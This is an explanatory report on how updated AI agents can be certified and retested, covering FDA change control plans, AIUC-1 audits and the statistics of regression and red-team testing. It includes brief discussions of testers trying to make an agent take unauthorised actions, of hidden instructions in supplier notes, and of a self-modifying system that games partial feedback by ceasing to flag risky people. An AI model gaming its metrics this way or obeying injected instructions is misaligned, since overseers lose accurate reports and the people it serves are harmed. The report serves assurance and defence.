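A developer may know what it changed in an agent when the people who rely on that agent do not. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes cases where users cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output. This can happen because nobody kept the necessary records, because users cannot get the records in time, or because the records are too technical to be useful. The employee who approves refunds above €200 could encounter all three problems in one year: a model swap that no one announced, a list of changes that only the software firm can open, and a notice about "revised tool schemas".

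Their main example is an imaginary system that helps doctors decide where to send stroke patients. After eight months of use, the developer retrains it because the hospitals' scanners have new firmware. Overall accuracy rises slightly and no new assessment is required, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know this keeps a patient who should have been transferred. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

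Telling users about every update would bury them in notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling them when the measurements have moved far enough from those at deployment. With m(t₀) for the measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) for those after update i, and ε for a chosen threshold, the developer informs users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

The simplest choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the software firm tracks how often the refund agent decides correctly, how often it approves a claim, and how often it asks for a photograph on a damage claim. In January these rates are 0.97, 0.80 and 1.00. After the firm rewords the prompt, they are 0.97, 0.83 and 0.60.

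Δ = 0 + 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43

With a threshold of 0.10, the firm has to tell the retailer, even though the agent is as accurate as before. This is sensible, because an employee who has always found a photograph in the file needs to know that a missing photograph no longer means something went wrong.

The rule only works for things that someone thought to measure. Without the figure for photographs, Δ would be 0.03 and the firm would not send a notice. In the stroke example, the developer would need a separate figure for elderly patients. Because the rule compares every version with the deployment baseline, once an update crosses the threshold, later ones may keep triggering notices about the same change. The firm could reset the baseline for notices each time the retailer acknowledges a notice, while keeping the January baseline for the certificate.

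Ferrario and Hatherley want notices to appear where people work, in a form that suits their job, such as a one-line banner for a doctor and the full record for an auditor. They don't measure whether this improves decisions, and leave that to future studies.

### How AIUC-1 and HITRUST handle changes

AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying a deployed configuration. According to AIUC, it applies to identified agentic systems. Accredited outside auditors assess the company's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. Sigman, whose firm Schellman carries out such audits, says the tests check the system in production for invented answers, hidden instructions, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.

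AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. Auditors would look for transaction limits, records of tool calls and settings that restrict the agent to approved tools. Testers would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and decide matters outside its task. These checks cover the January claim about payments well and partly cover the claim about limits. They would not establish that the agent settles 95% of cases correctly, and AIUC says that certification does not guarantee safety.

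According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the certified company keeps up the quarterly tests. The tests follow a calendar, and Sigman's account of the process mentions no change to an agent that would trigger an earlier one. If the retailer connected its bank-transfer tool the day after a quarterly test, the certificate might stay valid for three months before anyone tested the tool.

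AIUC's advice to banks is stricter. Its response to the Financial Stability Board lists material changes that should lead to a targeted reassessment, including new models, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and approval thresholds. At least five of the refund agent's six changes are on that list. AIUC-1 does require companies to have a policy for approving changes. This should catch changes that the certified company makes itself, but the software firm's policy would not necessarily cover a tool that the retailer adds.

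AIUC's many roles are another weakness. It writes the standard, helps companies close the gaps it finds, runs the tests and issues the certificate. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* adds that AIUC sells insurance for the agents, and that companies choose their own auditors and have discretion over what the assessment covers. The insurance could make AIUC more careful, since AIUC would pay for some of the failures it overlooked, but it also gives AIUC a reason to want more certified customers.

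Buyers could easily assume the result covers more than it does. Since June, companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry have been able to display an AIUC-1 trustmark on their listing. The mark appears beside the company's name, but the assessment covers particular agents, so the retailer would still have to ask whether it covered the refund agent, and in which configuration.

A requirement from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, takes the process approach. The assessor samples the company's records of changes to its AI models and checks that they include testing and approval. This takes little work and suits any speed of release, but the records will not include a change that nobody noticed. To find out whether the model provider had swapped the model behind the refund agent, the assessor would have to check the results of the repeated test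 claims and ask why they shifted in a week with no recorded change.

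## Can changes be approved before they are made?

A certificate for one exact configuration rarely stays valid after the next release. An assessor could avoid this by approving some future changes along with the agent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

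The FDA proposed such plans in a 2019 discussion paper. It issued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, but a maker has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. According to the 2024 text, a device whose maker departs from the plan will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

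### The three parts of a plan

The **description of modifications** lists each change the maker plans and the reason for it. It also covers how often updates will come, whether software or a person will apply them, and whether every device will get the same updates. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. All of them must keep the device within its intended use.

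The **modification protocol** sets out, for each change, how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result, release the update and inform users. The maker fixes the pass mark in advance and compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

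The restriction on retesting matters because results vary by chance. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing each test, a maker that could test it five times would have a 41% chance of passing at least once.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker compares the original device with a version containing each change on its own, and weighs the benefits and risks. The maker then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

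Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show the limits of a plan. In the first, a maker of software that analyses skin lesions plans to support more phones and tablets, provided their cameras meet a minimum specification. It can add two such phones without applying again, but needs a new application to use a thermal camera or to offer the software to patients instead of doctors. In the second, a maker retrains, as planned, its software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new application because it did not test the change as it had promised.

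### Devices that already have plans

UpDoc, which manages medication for adults with type 2 diabetes, is probably the closest authorised device to an AI agent. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc's maker calls it the first medical software cleared with language models that deal directly with patients. The FDA's database classifies it as a drug dose calculator and shows that the review took 85 days, from 29 September to 23 December 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a change control plan as one purpose of the application. Under the FDA's clearance letter, changes consistent with the plan need no new notification, but a major change in intended use requires one.

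Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans, has already been updated. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software uses version 1 when those data are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

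| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol required good evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 points worse than version 1 on either measure, and version 2 passed easily. The improvement was three more patients in each row, which could be due to chance.

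A 10-point margin is generous, since it corresponds to about eight of the 83 patients with the disease, but version 2 also had to meet the fixed targets set for the original. The research team included people from IMVARIA, Fibresolve's maker. The 300 patients came from the study that had supported version 1, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues point out that reusing them is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision. But if a maker tests every update on the same patients, it may gradually fit the software to them, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

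Only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to a study reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers could not identify what was stopping makers from using plans. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

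### A plan for the refund agent

In January, the software firm could have submitted the following plan along with the refund agent.

| Planned change | Limits | Tests before release | Release only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions about evidence | Same returns policy, tools and payment rules | January's test cases and persuasion tests, plus staged false claims | At least 95% of cases are correct, no limit is broken, and the agent catches false claims about as often as in January |
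| Change the step budget | Between 20 and 200 steps | The same tests at the new setting | The same results |
| Move to a newer model | Same provider, with a fixed version name | All of January's tests, in the current scaffold | The same results |

The first two rows cover the reworded prompt and the larger step budget. The retailer sets the budget, so the settings page should offer only values the firm has already tested.

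The third row covers a new model only if the firm can keep the old one until it has finished testing. The provider in the example replaced the model under the same name, so customers were using the new one before anyone had tested it. The firm would have departed from its plan without doing anything. To rely on this row, the firm needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version and notice of that version's withdrawal.

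The bank-transfer tool does not belong in the plan because it makes one of the certified claims false. As with the skin software for patients, the change brings new risks even though much of the technology stays the same.

The courier's free-text notes are also outside the plan, but the firm could have kept them away from the model. If its program had passed on only the four known status codes and discarded everything else, the courier's change would not have affected the agent. The firm could then have decided whether the notes were useful and sought approval before letting them in. With such a filter, new data from a supplier reaches the agent only after the firm changes its own program, and a plan can cover that change.

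The team of agents needs a new assessment. If the firm had designed the team by January, it could have submitted it for testing then. Otherwise, it could not have described the change specifically enough for approval in advance. The shared memory is also hard to approve in advance because it changes with every case. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests that makers set boundaries for them. But according to Healthcare Dive, it had not authorised any device that adapts during use as of November 2024.

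A plan could also reduce the number of certificates. The FDA allows "local adaptations", which vary by site, if the maker describes what justifies them. The software firm could define what a shop's returns policy may contain, such as time limits and excluded goods, and generate test cases from each new policy. A shop whose policy met the definition and passed the tests would not need its own certificate.

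The firm would have to consider the three planned changes together in its impact assessment. A newer model allowed 200 steps might exploit a vague instruction that caused no trouble with the old model or the old step limit. Since each change can be made or not, there are eight possible versions, including January's. The firm need not test all eight at the start, but it should test any version before releasing it.

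### An agent that may change only its scaffold

A firm that releases updates every week would want to automate these tests, and perhaps the search for improvements. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) proposes automating both for agents that handle credit applications. The agent may rewrite its instructions, its tool-calling logic and the way its components fit together, but not its weights. Every change must pass an automatic test, the "admission gate", and the system records the result before deploying anything. Akhtyamov keeps the weights fixed because a reviewer can read a change to a scaffold line by line, but can't read a change to weights that way.

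The experiment simulates one step of the process, a compliance check on people connected with an applicant. The program flags a person for an analyst if their name appears on a relevant list, such as a list of politicians, and they own at least 25% of a company. The authorities then reinterpret the rule. Depending on the run, they raise the ownership threshold, drop some of the lists, or count ownership through a chain of companies. Each time, the old settings flag too many people, and the system has to find a change that fixes this.

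The gate tests each proposed change on half of the past cases, which people have relabelled by writing the new rule as code. It admits the change if

g − 1.96 × SE(g) > 0 and r ≤ 0.005

Here g is the net reduction in the type of error that prompted the change, as a share of the cases where that error is possible, and SE(g) is its standard error. The first condition requires an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. The second limits r, the share of previously correct cases that the agent gets wrong after the change, to half a percent.

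In one run, the system proposed to stop flagging people who were on official lists. The change met the first condition because it corrected 287 false alarms and caused 4 new ones among 4,561 cases, a gain of 6.2 points. But the gate rejected it because it also got 864 of 6,696 previously correct cases (12.9%) wrong by clearing people the system should have flagged.

Akhtyamov compared the gate with a simpler rule, testing each in 90 runs. The simpler rule admits a change if it reduces the errors visible in the latest 500 cases.

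| | With the gate | With the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on the other half of the past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended up missing more than 10% of the people they should flag | 0 | 49 |

The gate rejected 5,640 changes because they brought no clear improvement and another 1,665 because they caused too many new errors.

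The simpler rule failed because it had data on only some of the mistakes. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they could find the false alarms but not most of the missed cases. The easiest way to reduce the errors they found was to stop flagging people. In one group of runs, the system ended up missing 79.7% of the people it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate looked perfect. A refund agent that learned from complaints could go wrong in the same way, because customers complain when they are refused a refund but rarely when they get one they did not deserve.

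The gate also blocked some good changes. In the hardest setting, it rejected the exactly correct change 24 times, and the system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. With the tolerance doubled to 1%, the system recovered in all 10. When Akhtyamov left the old labels on the past cases, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct one 470 times. People therefore still have to write the new rule, and the system will follow any mistake in it.

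The evidence is limited, mainly because the experiment contains no language model. The "agent" is a fixed rule that makes random errors in 2% of cases, and the proposals come from a short list that includes the right answer. The data are synthetic. Akhtyamov also concedes that the zero in the table is a weak result, because both halves of the past cases come from the same stream and follow the same rule.

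The gate would also have trouble with real agents, because a language model can make different mistakes each time it runs. In the simulation, the random errors fall on the same cases before and after a change. If they fell on a new 2% of cases in each run, about 2% of previously correct cases would turn wrong even if nothing had changed. That is four times the tolerance, so the gate would reject an exact copy of the current agent. To use it, the software firm would have to run each case several times or set a tolerance that allows for these random errors.

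### Plans that permit too much or too little

A firm could write a plan so broad that it allowed almost anything, for example "we may revise instructions and tools to improve performance". EU law leaves room for this because the AI Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance but, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, does not specify how precisely the provider must describe them. Akhtyamov suggests describing the permitted edits and the admission rule in the technical documentation. That works for a short list of settings, but the possible edits to instructions written in ordinary language can't be listed in this way.

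The FDA reviews a device maker's plan for changes before the changes are made. In its 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, it warns makers against listing "any/all modifications" they might make, according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. It wants only a few changes, each of which the maker can test. In its AI guidance, however, the FDA allows that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes.

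For agents, the range of changes a plan approves in advance should depend on which claims those changes can affect. If separate code ensures that refunds go only to the original card, the firm can rewrite the prompt as often as it likes without affecting that claim. But the claim that the agent resists persuasion depends on how the model responds to the prompt, so a plan should allow fewer kinds of rewording that could affect it and require more tests.

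The opposite complaint is that plans are too narrow. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses an EU proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices, and argues that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. This objection applies even more strongly to agents, since a useful new tool may not exist when the assessor approves the plan.

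A plan can partly solve this by describing a kind of tool instead of naming one, just as the skin software's plan describes a camera. The refund agent's plan could allow any look-up tool that returns one of a fixed set of values and cannot change records or move money. A second courier's tracking service would qualify, but the bank-transfer tool would not. The firm would still need to repeat its tests for each new tool, because even a harmless tool can make an agent worse at its job, as in TopoBench.

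Tools that fit no such description should go to the assessor. This is slower, but an assessor can't meaningfully approve tools whose risks nobody has considered. The FDA also expects most changes to a plan to need a new application, although it will focus its review on the parts that have changed most.

### Approving the developer instead

An assessor could avoid the need to predict changes by approving a company that makes good decisions about them. The FDA tried this with its Software Precertification pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The agency planned to assess how well each company developed and monitored its software. Companies that did well could then have released lower-risk products after a shorter review, or in some cases without one, and the FDA would have tracked how the products performed in use.

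The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that it could not put the approach into practice without new legislation. The pilot therefore never properly tested whether a good appraisal predicts safe updates. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve change control plans, which are easier to fit into existing law because the FDA still reviews a particular device and particular changes. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes the FDA's later policy on machine-learning software as an evolution of the pilot's approach.

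Companies can already have their management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor checks that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, controls their development and monitors them in use. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. It resembles the approval of a car maker's update process, but is not tied to the approval of any product. The company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer has to check the scope.

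If the software firm held this certificate, the retailer would know that the firm had a procedure for testing new prompts, but not whether the reworded prompt had passed. The retailer also would not know what counted as passing, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy for refund decisions.

Approving the company works better alongside a plan than in place of one. The FDA combines the two by requiring makers to carry out planned changes within a quality system that meets its regulations. For devices that need its strictest form of approval, the agency must refuse the plan if the maker's manufacturing methods or controls do not conform.

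Outside audits may soon become more common among companies that train large models. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards exist.

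Such audits could help the refund agent's developer if they covered how model providers test and announce new versions. But the agreement is with those six companies, not with the firms that build agents on their models.

### Firms that judge their own updates

Under a change control plan, the maker tests its own update and decides whether it has passed. The FDA does not see the result before release. If the maker later applies for a different change, it should summarise the earlier ones, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. A maker under commercial pressure could choose easy test cases, or find an innocent explanation for a failure and run the test again.

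A plan leaves the maker less freedom than the car rules do. A car maker decides whether an update matters, whereas a maker with a plan has already agreed which changes it may make, how it will test them and what result it needs. An inspector can compare the records with those commitments. The maker also faces legal penalties if it departs from the plan. A private certifier of agents could not impose such penalties; it could only withdraw the certificate, and would lose a customer by doing so.

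Monitoring after release will not reliably catch what the maker misses. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI on the market, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual deterioration, because it is not a reportable event. Monitoring the refund agent through incident reports would have the same weakness. A fraudulent payment of €5,000 would attract attention, but nobody would report that the agent had become slightly worse at assessing damaged shoes.

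An outside assessor could instead keep a set of test cases secret and run them on every release. This would extend the FDA's recommendation that makers keep test data away from the people developing the software. The firm could still release weekly if the tests ran automatically, and it could not choose easy cases or quietly repeat a failed test. But each result would reveal a little about the hidden cases, so after dozens of releases the firm might learn to pass them without improving the agent. The assessor would need funding to keep replacing the cases.

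## How much retesting does a change need?

The number of test cases an assessor needs for each release depends mainly on how large a drop in performance the certificate allows, so the assessor and the firm should agree on that margin before testing. A few dozen cases will miss all but the largest drops, while repeating the whole January assessment every week would be slow and expensive.

### Testing that an agent is no worse

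A simple rule is to accept an update unless it scores significantly worse than the old version, but it rewards small tests. Suppose the old version solves 40 of 50 tasks and the new one solves 35. With so few tasks, a drop of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the update passes.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the update. Drug researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a margin δ, and the update passes only if the results make that unlikely:

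(new score − old score) − 1.645 × SE > −δ

SE is the standard error of the difference, and the factor 1.645 sets a one-sided error rate of 5%. An update that is really worse by δ will therefore pass only about one time in 20. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and each version attempts n independent tasks, then

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

If the versions are equally good, the measured difference varies around zero. For the update to pass 80% of the time, δ must equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Solving for n gives

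n = 2.487² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ δ²

If both versions have a true success rate of 80% and the margin is 5 points, this is 6.18 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0025, or about 790 tasks per version. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks.

| Margin | Tasks per version, both at 80% | Tasks per version, both at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 790 | 140 |
| 2 points | 4,950 | 900 |
| 1 point | 19,800 | 3,600 |

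If the refund agent really settles 97% of cases correctly and must stay above 95%, its margin can be at most 2 points. The table also assumes that the update does no harm. With a baseline success rate of 80% and a 5-point margin, an update that is really one point worse would need about 1,260 tasks to have the same chance of passing.

Some results will be too uncertain to count as a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for retesting agents after changes, gives these a third verdict, "inconclusive". With a pass mark of 85%, a 90% success rate is inconclusive over 50 attempts but a pass over 200. For certification, an inconclusive result should mean more testing before release.

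### Shared tasks, repeated runs and related cases

Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, because only tasks that one version solves and the other fails affect the difference in scores. If two equally good versions differ in this way on a share q of tasks, q replaces the square bracket in the formula. Two versions that each solve 80% of tasks, with no tendency to solve the same ones, would differ on 32%, which again gives 790 tasks. If they differ on 16%, about 400 are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

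Random variation limits the saving, since even an unchanged agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 tasks, twice each, with the same model throughout. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, a 5-point margin requires about 300 tasks even if the update has no effect. A larger change would require more, about 580 tasks at the 23.5% disagreement between Qwen's two harnesses in *From Evidence to Action*.

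The releases solved between 23% and 39% of tasks, with no significant trend. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute these differences to changes in the harness. But given how often the two runs disagreed, chance alone would spread the scores of 35 identical releases over about 10 percentage points. Some of the 16-point range is therefore noise, though probably not all of it.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the noise more precisely by running 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. The noise remained when the researchers turned off random sampling of the model's words.

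Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In one example, two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens before one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. Only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point change takes about nine runs of the benchmark per version, and a 1-point change about 36.

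But repeating tasks has diminishing returns. In an example from Miller where task difficulty is evenly spread, running each task twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which tasks are in the test.

Related cases raise the number again. An assessor might write 79 stories about damaged parcels and make ten versions of each to reach 790 cases. If an agent that fails one version tends to fail the others, the test contains less information than 790 separate stories would. For groups of m cases with correlation ρ between their results, the required number grows by a factor of

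1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten versions of each story and a correlation of only 0.1, the assessor needs 1.9 times as many cases, or about 1,500. Miller found a much larger effect on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test would need nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the naive error implied.

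### Showing that an agent has not become more dangerous

For dangerous capabilities the test runs in the other direction, and an update passes only if the results make a rise of δ or more unlikely:

(new score − old score) + 1.645 × SE < δ

The required sample sizes are the same, but good tests of dangerous skills are scarce. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 hacking exercises. If two versions each solved 22% of them with one attempt per exercise, the comparison could reliably rule out only a rise of about 17 percentage points or more. Pairing results by exercise and repeating attempts would help, but not enough to detect a rise of one or two points.

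When even one success would be alarming, testers hope to see none. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when n ≈ 3 ÷ p, a result known as the rule of three.

| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all unsuccessful |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Suppose testers try 299 times to talk the refund agent out of its policy and never succeed. If 20,000 customers a year try the same thing, the result is still compatible with nearly 200 successes. If one test attempt had succeeded, testers would need 473 attempts instead of 299 to rule out a 1% success rate. The assessor has to decide before testing whether to allow the extra attempts, because otherwise a firm could keep adding more until the agent passed.

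Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares these numbers with existing safety tests. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on a test of that size. A clean result is therefore weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, though it is good evidence against a rate of 1%.

The attempts also have to be independent. If an expert sends 100 messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one attempt. A second attempt means starting again with a different tester or a fresh approach.

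Thousands of failed attempts put an upper limit only on the success rate of the methods the testers used. Kaur therefore recommends trying the same methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. For the refund agent, the firm could prepare a copy with a deliberately weak policy prompt. If a team of attackers breaks the weak copy in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable agent in 10%, one failed campaign against the real agent divides the odds that it is weak by nine. If the team instead breaks acceptable agents in 85% of its campaigns, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. If the team cannot break the weak copy, its failure to break the real agent is not reassuring.

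Fraud gets past the refund team only if both the agent that checks evidence and the agent that pays make a mistake, so testing each agent separately could be a shortcut if their errors were independent. Limiting each agent's error rate to 1% would then limit the chance that both make a mistake to one in 10,000. But two agents built on the same model may fall for the same story. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an earlier result for systems that fail only when every part fails. Without an assumption about how the failures are related, testing the parts gives no stronger guarantee than testing the whole.

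### Small losses that add up

Suppose an agent's true score starts at 80% and each of ten updates lowers it by one point. The assessor compares each update with the version before it, using 790 tasks and a 5-point margin. Each update has a better-than-even chance of passing, and the firm can revise and resubmit any that fail. After ten approved updates, the agent's true score is 70%, even though each loss was within the margin. Larger tests make this decline more likely, because a more precise test passes a one-point loss more reliably.

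If each update is compared only with the last approved version, small losses within the allowed margin can add up, a problem drug researchers call "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with two measures of accuracy and a 5-point margin on each. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below where they had started.

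If the assessor instead compares every version with the January version, an agent that has lost five points since then has a 5% chance of passing, whether the loss came in one step or many.

However, such a fixed baseline allows an agent that has improved to get worse again. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. A regulator using the original version as its baseline did little better than one that approved everything. If the refund agent rose from 97% to 99%, a later version could lose all of that gain and still match the January baseline.

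The baseline also goes out of date. The model provider may withdraw the January model, leaving the firm with stored results that it cannot repeat. Customers' claims and the returns policy change, so some January cases will no longer have the same right answer. The assessor then has to replace some cases, and can compare the old and new versions only on the cases that remain.

Feng and colleagues' solution is to require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. In their simulations, this stopped the decline and still let most improvements through. It requires few extra runs if the results from earlier versions are stored, but an update that must pass several comparisons is more likely to fail one by chance. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such guarantees hold only if the cases keep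 coming from the same population.

A bad update can pass by chance if the firm tries often enough. If a firm submitted one update a week, each worse by the full margin, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through within 20 weeks.

### Can fewer tasks do the job?

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied how well a subset of tasks can replace a full benchmark, using results from 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks. The method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to separate good agents from bad ones. It removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks that had enough tasks of medium difficulty.

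To see what happens under a new scaffold, Ndzomga selected tasks using all scaffolds but one, then predicted the results of agents in the remaining scaffold. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Predictions of the scores themselves were much worse. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. It was 0.65 for the new scaffold, compared with 0.90 when other agents in the same scaffold were available. On one web-navigation benchmark, R² was below zero, even though the ranking remained accurate.

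Rankings are more reliable than predicted scores under a new scaffold because many effects of a scaffold apply to all agents alike. If a new scaffold lowers every score by 10 points, the order stays the same, but every predicted score is 10 points too high. But the evidence on new scaffolds is limited, since seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each.

Ndzomga considers the method unsuitable for claims about absolute capability, and saying that an agent meets a pass mark is such a claim. Suppose the refund agent's full test has 1,000 cases, 60 of them of medium difficulty. The January version solves 30 of those and all 940 others, for a score of 97%. A new version solves 36 of the 60 but fails 40 of the easy cases. It scores higher on the selected medium-difficulty tasks, but its full score is 93.6%, so the certificate is no longer true.

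To test whether an agent meets a pass mark, it is safer to use a random sample of the full range of cases. The test needs many more cases if the agent's true score is only just above the mark. If the true score is 97%, about 630 independent cases give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 95%. If the true score is 96%, the same chance requires about 2,700 cases.

The assessor can still choose some cases according to the change. *CASPER* (2026) prioritises groups of related cases because a single failure may be noise and a total score can hide a loss in one area. After a change to the photograph rule, the assessor would test the refund agent's damage claims first. But small groups give imprecise results. If the assessor tests each version on 100 damage claims and the agent gets 97% right, the assessor can reliably rule out only losses of about 6 percentage points or more.

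Testers can also reduce the number of runs by checking results as they arrive and stopping once they are clear enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. Bhardwaj also compares patterns of behaviour, such as which tools an agent calls and how many steps it takes. This detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. A different pattern is not necessarily worse, so the comparison works best as a quick check for whether an agent needs a longer test.

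Testing costs vary widely. Bhardwaj estimates that 5,000 runs of a complex agent on a leading model would cost $25,000 to $75,000, but the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227. In Ndzomga's data, the median cost on a customer-service benchmark was $0.44 per task. At that price, running two versions on 790 tasks each would cost about $700, not counting the work of writing and checking the test cases.

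### A proposed grading for the six changes

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of important cases whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. The scheme below also adjusts the amount of testing to the change. It is a proposal, and no certification body uses it.

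The firm could record a change without retesting if it cannot affect what the model reads, what it can do or how long it can run, or if it stays within a range the assessor has already tested. Other changes to existing instructions or settings would need a short test. This would combine the cases most likely to be affected with a random sample of the rest, and compare the results with those from January and those of the best version since. A new model, a new structure, a new kind of action or a new source of text from outsiders would require a full reassessment.

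| Change | Proposed grade | Main thing to test |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Short test | True and false damage claims, with and without photographs |
| Bank-transfer tool | Full reassessment | Whether fraudsters can redirect payments |
| Free-text notes from the courier | Record only if the program discards them; otherwise full reassessment | Hidden instructions in the notes |
| New model under the old name | Full reassessment | Correct decisions and resistance to persuasion |
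| Step budget raised to 200 | Record only within a tested range; otherwise short test | Long cases and persistent customers |
| Team with shared memory | Full reassessment | Fraud that each agent leaves to another, and false notes in memory |

The new model gets a full reassessment even if it is better overall. *ReCatcher* (2025), a tool for comparing models that write code, found that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The assessor can skip only the tests of the code that enforces the €200 limit, because that code has not changed.

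Changes to the control loop are harder to grade. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that quality fell most often after changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context, and rarely after changes to security or extension features. Every change they describe as lowering quality had passed the project's automated checks. A change to how the program compresses old messages should therefore get at least a short test, even if the developer considers it routine.

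If the refund agent's new and old versions disagree on 3% of cases, a short test with a 2-point margin requires about 460 cases, or roughly $200 at the median price in Ndzomga's data. Attempts at persuasion would add a few hundred runs. The assessor should also repeat the full January test every quarter, whatever the grades in between, to catch small losses and unreported changes.

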